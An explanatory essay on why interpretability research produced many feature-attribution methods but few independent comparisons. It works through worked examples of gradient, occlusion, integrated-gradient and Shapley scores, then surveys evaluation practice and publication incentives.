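# Why interpretability research produced many methods and few comparisons

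## What are attribution methods, and why do they give different answers?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine learning model produces the outputs it does. Training adjusts millions of numerical weights in a neural network until it does well on a set of examples, but a person reading the finished weights can learn almost nothing about why the network labeled one photograph "dog" and another "cat". Since about 2013, a large part of the field has worked on explaining single outputs. An attribution method takes one input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, and estimates how much each piece of it contributed to the network's output. Researchers have produced dozens of these methods in the last decade, as Sarpong and Commey note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

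People want attribution methods partly because they can reveal flaws that a model's accuracy doesn't. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. Their attribution method showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which was a quirk of the dataset. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class.

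A model f takes an input x with features x₁, …, xₙ (pixels, words or table columns) and returns a number f(x), such as its score for "dog". An attribution method returns n numbers, one for each feature's contribution to f(x). For an image, researchers usually draw these numbers as a saliency map, a second image laid over the first. Many methods also need a reference input x′, an "empty" input such as a black image, because how much a pixel contributed depends on what the image is compared with.

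### The main families

The gradient is the score that takes the least computation. In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the weight wᵢ measures how strongly feature i affects the output. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the weights of that approximation as scores. The score of feature i is ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes slightly. For colour images, the paper scores each pixel by the largest absolute value among its colour channels. One backward pass through the network, which training also uses, computes all the scores.

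Occlusion is cruder and easier to picture. It scores a feature as f(x) minus the output after replacing that feature with its reference value. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's probability for the correct class at each position. In one photograph, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if a ball stayed visible, the network's first guess became "tennis ball".

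Integrated gradients came out of a complaint about plain gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. As x goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, because the function has been flat since x = 1. Their method collects gradients along the whole way. It moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x, averages the gradient over that line, and multiplies by the distance the feature has travelled:

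IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The scores then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that goes by the name of completeness.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. Start with no features present and add them one by one in some order, crediting each with the change in output at the moment it enters. Do this for every possible order and take the average. If v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present, the result is

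φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. With n features there are n! orders, so in practice programs sample or approximate. Somebody also has to decide what "only the features in S are present" means for a network that expects a complete input. One can fill the gaps with reference values, or take the average output over the inputs that share the features in S. Sarpong and Commey point out that filling in from a reference distribution and conditioning on the known features agree only when the features are statistically independent.

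LIME, the method behind the newsgroup example, fits a small model around a single prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues switch off random subsets of words, or of image patches, and ask the network for its output on each altered version. They weight each version by its closeness to the original, with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) for a version z at distance D, and then fit a linear model h with only a few terms so as to minimise

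Σ π(z) × (f(z) − h(z))².

The coefficients of h are the scores. The user chooses the kernel width σ, which sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Lundberg and Lee showed that a particular weighting makes the same kind of regression return Shapley values exactly, and that LIME's weighting does not.

Class activation maps apply only to convolutional networks, the usual design for images. The last convolutional layer of such a network holds a stack of small grids, each recording where a pattern occurs in the picture. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) averages the gradient of the class score over each grid Aᵏ to get that grid's weight αₖ, then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero: L = ReLU(Σ αₖAᵏ). In networks of the time, the resulting map had 14 by 14 cells and was stretched to fit the photograph. Such a map can show where a cat is, but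 not which details of the cat mattered.

The remaining family changes the rules of the backward pass. An ordinary backward pass blocks the signal at every ReLU unit that received a negative input on the way forward. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also blocked the signal wherever it was itself negative, and named the result guided backpropagation. It is a variant of the gradient, in the sense that it changes one step of an existing method and keeps the aim. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), starts from the output score and hands it back layer by layer. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each sent forward:

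Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, and the inner sum runs over all the units k that feed j. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number near zero. The total relevance is meant to stay the same from layer to layer. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje report in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) that LRP in its original form equals the gradient multiplied by the input, up to a scaling factor. Their method, DeepLIFT, passes back differences from a reference input.

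### One function, two rankings

On a linear model with a zero reference, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give feature i the same score, wᵢxᵢ. They come apart once features interact. A function of three variables is enough to see it:

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.3·x₃

Suppose g scores a loan application. The features x₁ and x₂ are two proofs of income, either of which is enough, and x₃ is an old bank account, which adds a small bonus to the score. The applicant has all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1) and g = 1.3. The reference input is an empty file, (0, 0, 0), with g = 0.

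The gradient method gives x₁ and x₂ a score of 0. Their sum at this input is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so changing either one slightly doesn't change the output. The third feature scores 0.3.

*Occlusion.* Without x₁, the first term, min(1, 0 + 1), is still 1, so x₁ scores 0. The same goes for x₂. Without x₃, the output falls from 1.3 to 1, so x₃ scores 0.3.

*Integrated gradients* averages each input's gradient along the path (α, α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. On this path x₁ + x₂ = 2α, which reaches the cap at α = ½. The gradient for x₁ is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so it averages 0.5. The same holds for x₂. The gradient for x₃ is 0.3 throughout.

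A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features can be added, and three features have six orders. x₁ adds 1 in the three orders where it comes before x₂, and 0 in the three where it comes after, because the cap has already been reached. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.5, as is x₂'s. x₃ adds 0.3 in every order, so its value is 0.3.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum | Highest score |
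|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | x₃ |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | x₃ |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | x₁ and x₂ |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | x₁ and x₂ |

Depending on the method, the bank account is either the most or the least important feature of the application, even though all the calculations are correct. Gradient and occlusion measure how the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Either proof of income is enough without the other, so both methods assign each proof 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the output's entire rise from 0 to 1.3 among the features. The two proofs together account for 1 of that rise, and because they are symmetric, each gets 0.5.

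An applicant who wants to know which single document she can leave out should use the occlusion scores, and an auditor who wants to know what makes up the 1.3 should use the Shapley values. Both can still misread them. The applicant may conclude from the two zeros that she can drop both proofs, which would lose her a full point. The auditor may conclude from the 0.5 that removing one proof lowers the total by half a point, when removing only one changes nothing.

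If the first term of g becomes x₁·x₂, a product that Sarpong and Commey use as an example, the bank requires both proofs. Integrated gradients and Shapley values still return (0.5, 0.5, 0.3), the same as when one proof was enough, while gradient and occlusion rise to (1, 1, 0.3). Gradient and occlusion can therefore distinguish "either will do" from "both required", but they give a redundant feature the same zero as an irrelevant one.

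Some researchers regard the zeros as simply a mistake. The first term of g is the small network Shrikumar and colleagues used to illustrate what they considered a failure of both gradients and occlusion. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an axiom that if the input and the reference differ in only one feature, and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Gradients violate this axiom, which is a fair objection to reading a gradient as a share of the output. But the axiom doesn't rule out the zeros in the table, because occlusion satisfies it and still returns (0, 0, 0.3) for g. When only one feature differs, its occlusion score is the whole difference in output. Ruling out occlusion's answer for g requires completeness, which means deciding in advance that the scores should divide up the output.

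The other families either split credit between the two proofs or give them none, depending on their settings. LIME returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) if its regression weights all eight on/off versions of the application equally and has no limit on the number of terms. As the kernel narrows, the versions missing a single feature increasingly determine the fit, and the scores approach (0, 0, 0.3). To run the backward-pass methods, one can write min(1, s) as 1 − ReLU(1 − s). Guided backpropagation and original LRP then give each proof 0, while DeepLIFT's basic rule gives each 0.5. Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, which g lacks.

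The reference matters as much as the method. If the reference is a file that already holds the first proof, (1, 0, 0), integrated gradients also return (0, 0, 0.3), because the cap is reached before the path begins. Integrated gradients and Shapley values do not always agree with each other either. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3), with a zero reference, integrated gradients assign everything to x₁, the smaller value, which limits the output, while Shapley values split the total evenly between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other", even though they were proposing integrated gradients.

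Attribution methods also disagree on real data, not just on toy functions. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) measured how far the explanations from six methods diverged across four real datasets and eight models. Of the data scientists interviewed for the study, 84% said they ran into such disagreements in their daily work.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of the disagreement comes from reference values. They trained networks on artificial data in which the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ had an average of 2. The gradient for X₂ was near 1 on every row, because its coefficient is 1. Gradient times input gave roughly the value of X₂, which averages 2. Integrated gradients with the average row as reference gave the difference between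 X₂ and its average, which centres on 0. All three are sensible descriptions of the same linear effect. But Koenen and Wright acknowledge that their simulations had no interactions between features and no correlated features. These omissions seem to matter, because occlusion and Shapley values rank the features of g in opposite ways in the table above, even though both use the reference (0, 0, 0).

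Uniqueness theorems have not settled which method is best either. Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of one term per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the terms add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable features alike. Both theorems are correct, but each covers only one class of methods, and the conditions chosen determine which method in that class qualifies. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) argues that the usual axioms are too restrictive and sees no consensus on what a "correct" explanation would be.

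### What it would take to test them

Saliency maps developed within image classification, a field that had a simple way to settle which model was better. People label a large set of photographs, everyone runs their model on the same held-back portion, and the model with the fewest errors wins. A shared benchmark like this is a fixed set of tasks, models or data, together with scoring rules, that different groups use to test their methods. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, a convolutional network had an error rate of 16.4% against 26.1% for the runner-up, so even people who disliked its design could hardly dispute that it classified better. Zeiler and Fergus single out this result as the most notable of several then-recent successes for such networks.

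The paper that introduced guided backpropagation used both standards. Springenberg and colleagues reported that their classifier had an error rate of 9.08% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, compared with 9.69% for the best earlier network under the same conditions. For their attribution method, they printed pictures and observed that these were sharper and cleaner than those from older methods.

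An image classifier can be checked against labels, but the ground truth for an attribution method would be independent knowledge of what the model relied on, which human labelers can't supply. A person can draw a box around a butterfly, but in one picture from Sundararajan and colleagues, their method also marked pixels on the leaf beneath it, and the network may well have used the leaf. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does, and it can conflict with how sensible the explanation looks to people. A faithful explanation of the newsgroup classifier highlights "Posting" and "Host", which looks absurd. An explanation that highlighted only religious vocabulary would have looked much better but misled readers about what the classifier used.

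Researchers can test attribution methods on a model or dataset whose workings are known, but this doesn't always settle which answer is right. The formula for g is fully known, and it does not determine whether x₁ deserves 0 or 0.5. Koenen and Wright reviewed earlier work and found that some tests on artificial data take the exact gradients as the truth, while others take Shapley values. A method's result in such a test depends partly on which of the two is used.

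Where there is no ground truth, researchers use a proxy metric, a score that stands in for a quality they cannot measure directly. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) defines two common ones. Sufficiency measures how much of the model's confidence remains when researchers keep only the k highest-scoring features and blank out the rest. Sensitivity measures how much confidence is lost when they blank out the top k features instead. A good attribution should do well on both.

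Both have a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues described in 2017. A photograph with holes in it is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's confidence may collapse for that reason alone. A tester then cannot tell whether a bad result comes from the strange input, a flaw in the model or a flaw in the attribution method. They said every empirical test they could think of had this problem, so they turned to axioms.

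The two kinds of proxy can also favour different features, on g or on real systems. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) took explanations in which language models cited three features behind a decision. It ranked those features once by whether altering them changed the decision and once by whether keeping them preserved it. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical orderings, was between 0.18 and 0.35 when the models recommended an advisor and between 0.38 and 0.87 when they monitored prompts.

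Attribution explains a network's output by assigning credit to its inputs, even when a method such as Grad-CAM uses the network's internals to compute the scores. Mechanistic interpretability is a separate line of research that aims to explain a network's behaviour by its internal components and representations, and its objects of study include circuits and sparse autoencoders. In the loan example, an attribution is three numbers, while a mechanistic explanation would describe how the network adds x₁ and x₂, caps the sum at 1, and then adds 0.3 times x₃. From that description, a reader could work out every row of the table and see that one proof of income is enough.

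## How many methods appeared, and how were they tested?

Many of the attribution methods published since 2013 are variants of earlier ones. The table shows two series of these variants, one starting from the plain gradient and the other from class activation maps.

| Year | Method | Starts from | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Deconvolution | – | Runs a signal backward through the network, blocking it at a ReLU unit wherever it is negative |
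| 2013 | Gradient | – | Blocks the signal wherever the unit's own input was negative |
| 2014 | Guided backpropagation | Both of the above | Applies both blocking rules |
| 2016 | Class activation mapping (CAM) | – | Adds up the last layer's grids, using the classifier's own weights |
| 2016 | Grad-CAM | CAM | Uses averaged gradients as the weights, so the network needs no special final layer |
| 2017 | SmoothGrad | Gradient | Averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image |
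| 2017 | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM | Replaces the plain average of gradients with a weighted one, positive gradients only |
| 2018 | VarGrad | SmoothGrad | Takes the variance of the noisy maps, not their average |
| 2020 | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM | Weights each grid by how far the class score falls without it |
| 2020 | Score-CAM | Grad-CAM | Weights each grid by the class score of an image masked with it |

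### What each paper offered as evidence

Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvolution and the gradient are essentially the same computation except for the rule at ReLU units. They also tested their saliency maps numerically, by turning each map into a box around the object and entering the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against the winner's 29.9%. This was respectable because their network had learned from image labels alone, without boxes. But a map could score well in the contest by covering the object, whether or not the network relied on that object.

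SmoothGrad began with a complaint about how gradient maps look. They tend to highlight scattered pixels that mean nothing to a person. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that a pixel's gradient can swing sharply between two images that look identical, so they averaged the map M over n copies of the image x, each with its own random noise εᵢ:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + εᵢ)

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Adding noise of 10% to 20% of the image's range of values gave the best-looking maps, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. The SmoothGrad paper also relied on visual inspection to compare methods. In a random sample of 200 images, its maps were judged more coherent than those of plain gradients or integrated gradients, meaning that the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. The paper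 acknowledges that there was no ground truth for a numerical test, and that nobody could say in advance whether the noise in the original maps was a flaw or a true picture of how the network classifies. If it was a true picture, smoothing makes the map less faithful.

VarGrad is a small change to SmoothGrad, but it measures something different. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (Seo and colleagues, 2018) credits VarGrad to Adebayo and colleagues and analyses it mathematically. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), the analysis found that VarGrad is independent of the gradient and captures higher-order derivatives. In a linear model, for example, the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input, so SmoothGrad returns the model's weights, while VarGrad returns zero for every feature, however large its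 weight. In the loan example, the old bank account always adds 0.3 to the score, so SmoothGrad would give it 0.3 and VarGrad would give it 0.

Most papers in the other line differ in how they choose the weights of the grids (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026, *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*). Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argued in *Grad-CAM++* that Grad-CAM's weights favour whatever takes up the most space. Suppose three grids of 80 cells each detect a different object, and the objects cover 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 on those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the two smaller objects fade from the map. Grad-CAM++ weights the cells so that all three grids count equally.

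Chattopadhyay and colleagues offered much more evidence for Grad-CAM++ than the SmoothGrad paper offered for its method. They proposed new metrics for faithfulness, ran a localisation test, and asked people which maps gave them more trust in the network. Grad-CAM++ did better than Grad-CAM on all three. But they used Grad-CAM as the standard baseline throughout, because they considered it the state of the art, and they had designed the faithfulness metrics themselves. Also, a map that increases trust isn't necessarily faithful.

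Score-CAM does not use gradients. It enlarges each grid to the size of the photograph and uses it as a mask, leaving mainly the regions where the grid is active. The network's class score for the masked photograph then determines the grid's weight, using the formula given in *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023). Each grid needs its own forward pass, so the method can require thousands. According to Eshghi and colleagues, the evidence for Score-CAM included localisation tests and cleaner-looking maps, and the evidence for Ablation-CAM included localisation and trust. They also note that papers in the Score-CAM style often report Average Drop, the confidence a network loses when its input is only the highlighted region. Score-CAM sets its weights by nearly the same procedure, so part of any advantage it shows on this metric may come from that similarity.

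Later researchers combined class activation maps with most of the other families. Integrated Grad-CAM averages gradients along a path, Relevance-CAM takes its weights from LRP, LIFT-CAM takes them from DeepLIFT, and ShapleyCAM approximates Shapley values. New variants still appear. In November 2026, Sahar, Madni and colleagues introduced ADAPT-CAM in *One Size Doesn't Fit All*. It reduces a grid's weight where the gradient changes quickly and re-estimates its own settings for each image. They describe the earlier variants as successive fixes: Grad-CAM's averaging missed small objects, Grad-CAM++ was still sensitive to noisy gradients, and Smooth Grad-CAM++ reduced the noise but could lose fine detail.

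### How 312 new methods were tested

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, surveyed how researchers test new explanation methods. They searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words beginning with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret", and found 606 papers. After they removed workshop papers, tutorials and papers off the subject, 361 remained, of which 312 introduced a method for explaining a model. They then read the main text of each paper and recorded how the explanations had been evaluated, excluding tests of the model's accuracy or the method's speed.

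Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look reasonable. Quantitative evaluations appeared in 58% and user studies in 22%, so at least 13% had both. Only 23% of the user studies, or about 16 papers, recruited experts in the field where people would use the explanations.

Much of the quantitative evaluation was narrow. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve qualities of an explanation, including correctness (their word for faithfulness), compactness, and coherence, which is agreement with what people already know or believe. Of the 181 papers with quantitative results, 73 measured only one quality, often coherence, and another 56 measured two. A typical coherence test compares a heatmap with a person's outline of the object, and it has the same weakness as the ImageNet localisation contest. The 58% figure therefore overstates how many papers tested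 faithfulness.

The review also counted papers that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one. It found none from 2014 to 2016, 1 in 2017, 3 in 2018, 16 in 2019 and 29 in 2020. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the rise may be a sign of a maturing field. Over the whole period, though, there were 49 such papers and 312 that introduced a method, or about one for every six. Some of the 49 only applied a method, so even fewer were independent comparisons. A paper that introduces a method can also compare it with older ones, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues did, but its authors have a stake in the result.

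### Are there hundreds of attribution methods?

The 312 papers cover every kind of explanation, including decision trees, typical examples and written justifications, so they are not evidence for the hundreds of attribution methods that people sometimes claim exist. Feature importance scores appear in 27% of the papers and heatmaps in 21%. Some papers may include both, so the number with at least one is between about 84, if every heatmap paper also includes importance scores, and about 150, if none does. Another 21% mark parts of the input as simply relevant or not, and a broad definition of attribution would add some of these. A strict definition would exclude some of the papers already counted, because about half of the 312 build the explanation into a new model and so offer no method that can be applied to an existing one.

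The search also missed many papers. Those that introduced integrated gradients and DeepLIFT have none of the search words in their titles. Grad-CAM++ and Ablation-CAM appeared at a conference outside the twelve, and Score-CAM appeared at a workshop, and the review excluded workshop papers.

Counts made after 2020 are narrower. *MetaCAM* (2023) sorts 11 existing variants of class activation maps into groups. Sarpong and Commey's survey includes 56 papers that introduced an attribution method. They searched in early 2025 but picked papers to illustrate a taxonomy, without trying to be complete. Eshghi and colleagues looked only for class activation maps and collected 57 papers published since 2016, leaving out any that merely used Grad-CAM as a tool. Some of the 57 actually describe ways of training a network to locate objects, such as hiding random patches of its training images. The collection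 also lacks at least five variants that Sahar and colleagues discuss, including XGrad-CAM, Smooth Grad-CAM++ and Master-CAM.

One family has around sixty methods if we define it loosely. Adding methods derived from gradients, LRP, LIME and Shapley values probably brings the total above one hundred. There may be hundreds if every new weighting rule counts as a method, but these counts don't establish that.

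### Has testing improved?

Testing improved slowly up to 2020. In the sample of Nauta and colleagues, the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly between 2016 and 2020 and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier surveys had found less testing. In one from 2018, only 5% of papers evaluated and quantified their method's interpretability. In another, covering 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues take the difference as a sign of progress, but they acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have contributed to it.

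*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database and identified a human study in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. This is far below the earlier 22%, probably in large part because the two surveys counted differently. Nauta and colleagues read all their papers. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms did not include the common phrase "user study". They also did not limit the 18,254 to papers that introduce a method. The 0.7% is therefore best read as a minimum, and it is weak evidence of whether testing got better or worse after 2020. A more informative result is that, of the 237 papers they read that were on topic and used the language of human testing, 109 had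 tested nothing on humans.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough review of automatic metrics, which need no human participants. The review, whose database search ended in January 2025, found 362 papers that proposed a metric or a variant of one. It sorted the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that a new metric is usually introduced alongside a new explanation method. The same people can therefore choose both the method and the test.

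Researchers keep proposing metrics but have not agreed on a test. Eighteen of the 41 groups of metrics directly target faithfulness, yet Dembinsky and colleagues found no universally accepted way to measure it. Few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. Metrics in the largest group, with 119 papers, compare explanations with a supposedly known answer, which may come from artificial data or human annotators. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that human annotations tend to measure plausibility, not faithfulness. They also warn that a good score on a metric is weak evidence when the method optimises that metric while building its explanations. Because they collected only papers that proposed metrics, their review cannot show what share of new methods now gets a quantitative test, so it doesn't update the 58%.

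Researchers have many metrics for class activation maps, but Eshghi and colleagues report that papers differ in the network layer, input size, threshold and masking method they use. They therefore did not merge results from different papers into one ranking and compared methods only within a shared protocol. One such comparison used a deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how fast the network's confidence falls, and an insertion test, which adds them back to a blank or blurred image. It ran every method on the same network with ImageNet photographs, and the newer methods did not always beat the older ones on both tests.

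## Why were new methods rewarded more than comparisons?

Among the conference papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, about six introduced an explanation method for every one that only applied or tested existing methods. Researchers at the time proposed several reasons: reviewers liked novelty, pictures persuaded people, variants were easy to produce, theorems replaced tests, and nobody agreed on what an explanation was for. Almost all the support for these reasons is argument and personal experience. The best data come from two neighbouring fields, and they show how often comparisons were missing or unfair, but not why.

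### What reviewers asked for

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where a few reviewers judge each submission in a single round. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote that this process "places a premium on technical novelty". They suspected that the field's growth since about 2012 had made things worse, because each reviewer had more papers to read and fewer reviewers had experience. A paper that compares existing methods would struggle with both kinds of reviewer they described: newcomers, who may be more likely to demand a new design, and overworked veterans, who may fall back on a checklist.

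Lipton and Steinhardt labelled their account of the causes speculation and did not analyse any reviews, but they did document the effects. In one of their examples, Melis and colleagues re-examined a series of published improvements credited to new network designs and found that the gains came from better tuning. When every network got equal tuning, the LSTM, a design that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. Authors may have stressed novelty to please reviewers, but honest mistakes would produce the same pattern. A direct measurement would compare how reviewers treat new methods and comparisons of similar quality, though it would still miss the comparisons that researchers never wrote because they expected rejection.

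The demand for novelty also can't be the complete explanation, because image classification papers went through the same conferences and routinely compared methods. In a field with an agreed test, researchers have to show that a new method beats the old ones, so the demand for novelty itself produces comparisons. Attribution researchers had no such test, so they could meet the demand without comparing methods.

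Written review criteria allowed comparisons. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, long asked reviewers to judge quality, clarity, originality and significance. A careful comparison can do well on quality, clarity and significance, but its originality is harder to argue for.

In 2021 NeurIPS opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) explained that the vast majority of the community worked on algorithm design and that many people tested their algorithms on whatever data was convenient. The track got its own reviewing rules, outlined in *Dataset and Benchmark Track 2* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021). Reviewers would check how authors had collected their data and whether it was biased. Authors did not have to stay fully anonymous, since a dataset often reveals who made it. In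 its first year the track accepted 174 of the 484 papers it received, or 36% (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*). Since 2022 its papers have appeared in the main proceedings (NeurIPS, *Datasets and Benchmarks*).

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that began in 2022, changed the criteria more directly. It asks reviewers whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the paper. It does not require novelty.

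Both changes came after most of the well-known attribution methods. The 484 submissions show that many people had work on datasets and benchmarks to publish, but they don't show that reviewers had been rejecting such work before. The NeurIPS track also favors novelty in a sense, because it is mainly for new datasets and new benchmarks, and a paper that reruns old methods on an old benchmark fits it less well.

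### Pictures and cheap variants

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blamed the "seductive allure of visualization". A vivid picture can give people a strong feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful. They argued that gradient-based saliency maps naturally emphasise edges, which also catch the human eye, so these maps tend to outline something a person recognises even if they reflect little about the network. Researchers who judge maps by eye can also unintentionally choose the most convincing examples.

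Leavitt and Morcos cited two experiments on whether saliency maps help people. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that the maps did not help people predict how a network would answer questions about images. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that the maps helped people only slightly in predicting a network's output for new images. Neither experiment involved peer reviewers. The closest evidence about reviewers comes from Nauta and colleagues, who found that 33% of accepted papers with a new method had only anecdotal support. Reviewers at leading conferences evidently accepted this level of support, but we can only guess whether the pictures persuaded them.

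Pictures may be only one form of a broader problem. Leavitt and Morcos described a similar episode in research on single neurons, which appealed to people because they could put a neuron's meaning into words. Radford and colleagues found a neuron in a text-predicting network that responded to sentiment, and the finding became influential. When Donnelly and Roegiest later switched the neuron off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

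As a remedy, they proposed stating hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Their example of a useless hypothesis is that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions, because nobody can say what result would contradict it. A much better hypothesis is that switching off neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. By this standard, the SmoothGrad paper's claim that its maps looked more coherent was weak, because it didn't predict what the network would do if someone altered the highlighted pixels.

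Another suggested cause is that variants are easy to make. Guided backpropagation combines two existing rules for blocking a signal, and anyone can try it on a downloaded network without training anything. A user study takes much more work. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that even simple experiments with people take time and money and need ethical approval, which may be more than a machine learning researcher can manage. The paper gives no figures, but the argument is plausible, and it may help explain why only 22% of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' sample had a user study.

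Low computing requirements may explain why there were so many variants, but they are a poor explanation for the shortage of automatic comparisons. If one method needs a single backward pass through a downloaded network, running ten such methods on the same photographs also takes little compute. Leavitt and Morcos remarked that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* got most of its conclusions from two simple tools, randomisation and a rank correlation.

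### Theorems in place of tests

Sundararajan and colleagues had turned to axioms out of distrust of empirical tests. But an axiom is also a test of a kind, since one counterexample shows that a method violates it. Leavitt and Morcos describe one from the integrated gradients paper, implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. The loan example from earlier shows how a method can fail. Let s = x₁ + x₂ be the number of proofs of income. A network can compute the capped term min(1, s) in at least two ways:

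A: 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

B: s − ReLU(s − 1)

Both networks give the same output for every s. For an applicant with both proofs, s = 2. In network A, the ReLU unit receives 1 − 2 = −1, so guided backpropagation blocks the signal there and each proof scores 0. In network B, the ReLU unit receives +1, but the minus sign in front of it makes the signal coming back from the output −1. Guided backpropagation also blocks negative signals, so only the direct path from s is left, and each proof scores 1. The old bank account scores 0.3 in both networks. Switching from network A to network B therefore moves the proofs of income from the least important features to the most important, although the bank would still give every applicant the same score. The plain gradient passes this test because it is 0 in both networks. In network B, the two paths contribute 1 and −1, which cancel.

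This is a serious flaw in guided backpropagation, and the axiom reveals it without any tests on photographs. But an axiom can't rank the methods that satisfy it. The gradient, occlusion, integrated gradients and exact Shapley values are all implementation invariant because they depend only on the function, yet they give different results for the loan. The uniqueness theorems don't establish which method is best either, but a paper with such a theorem could present its method as the right one without comparing it to the others.

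Reviewers may have accepted mathematics instead of evidence. Lipton and Steinhardt thought that equations impress reviewers. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, and he took this as a realistic view of how reviewing works. The two also criticised theorems that have little to do with a paper's main claim. One example was in the paper on Adam, a popular training algorithm. It included a convergence theorem for a simpler class of problems than the one the paper was about, and the proof later turned out to be wrong.

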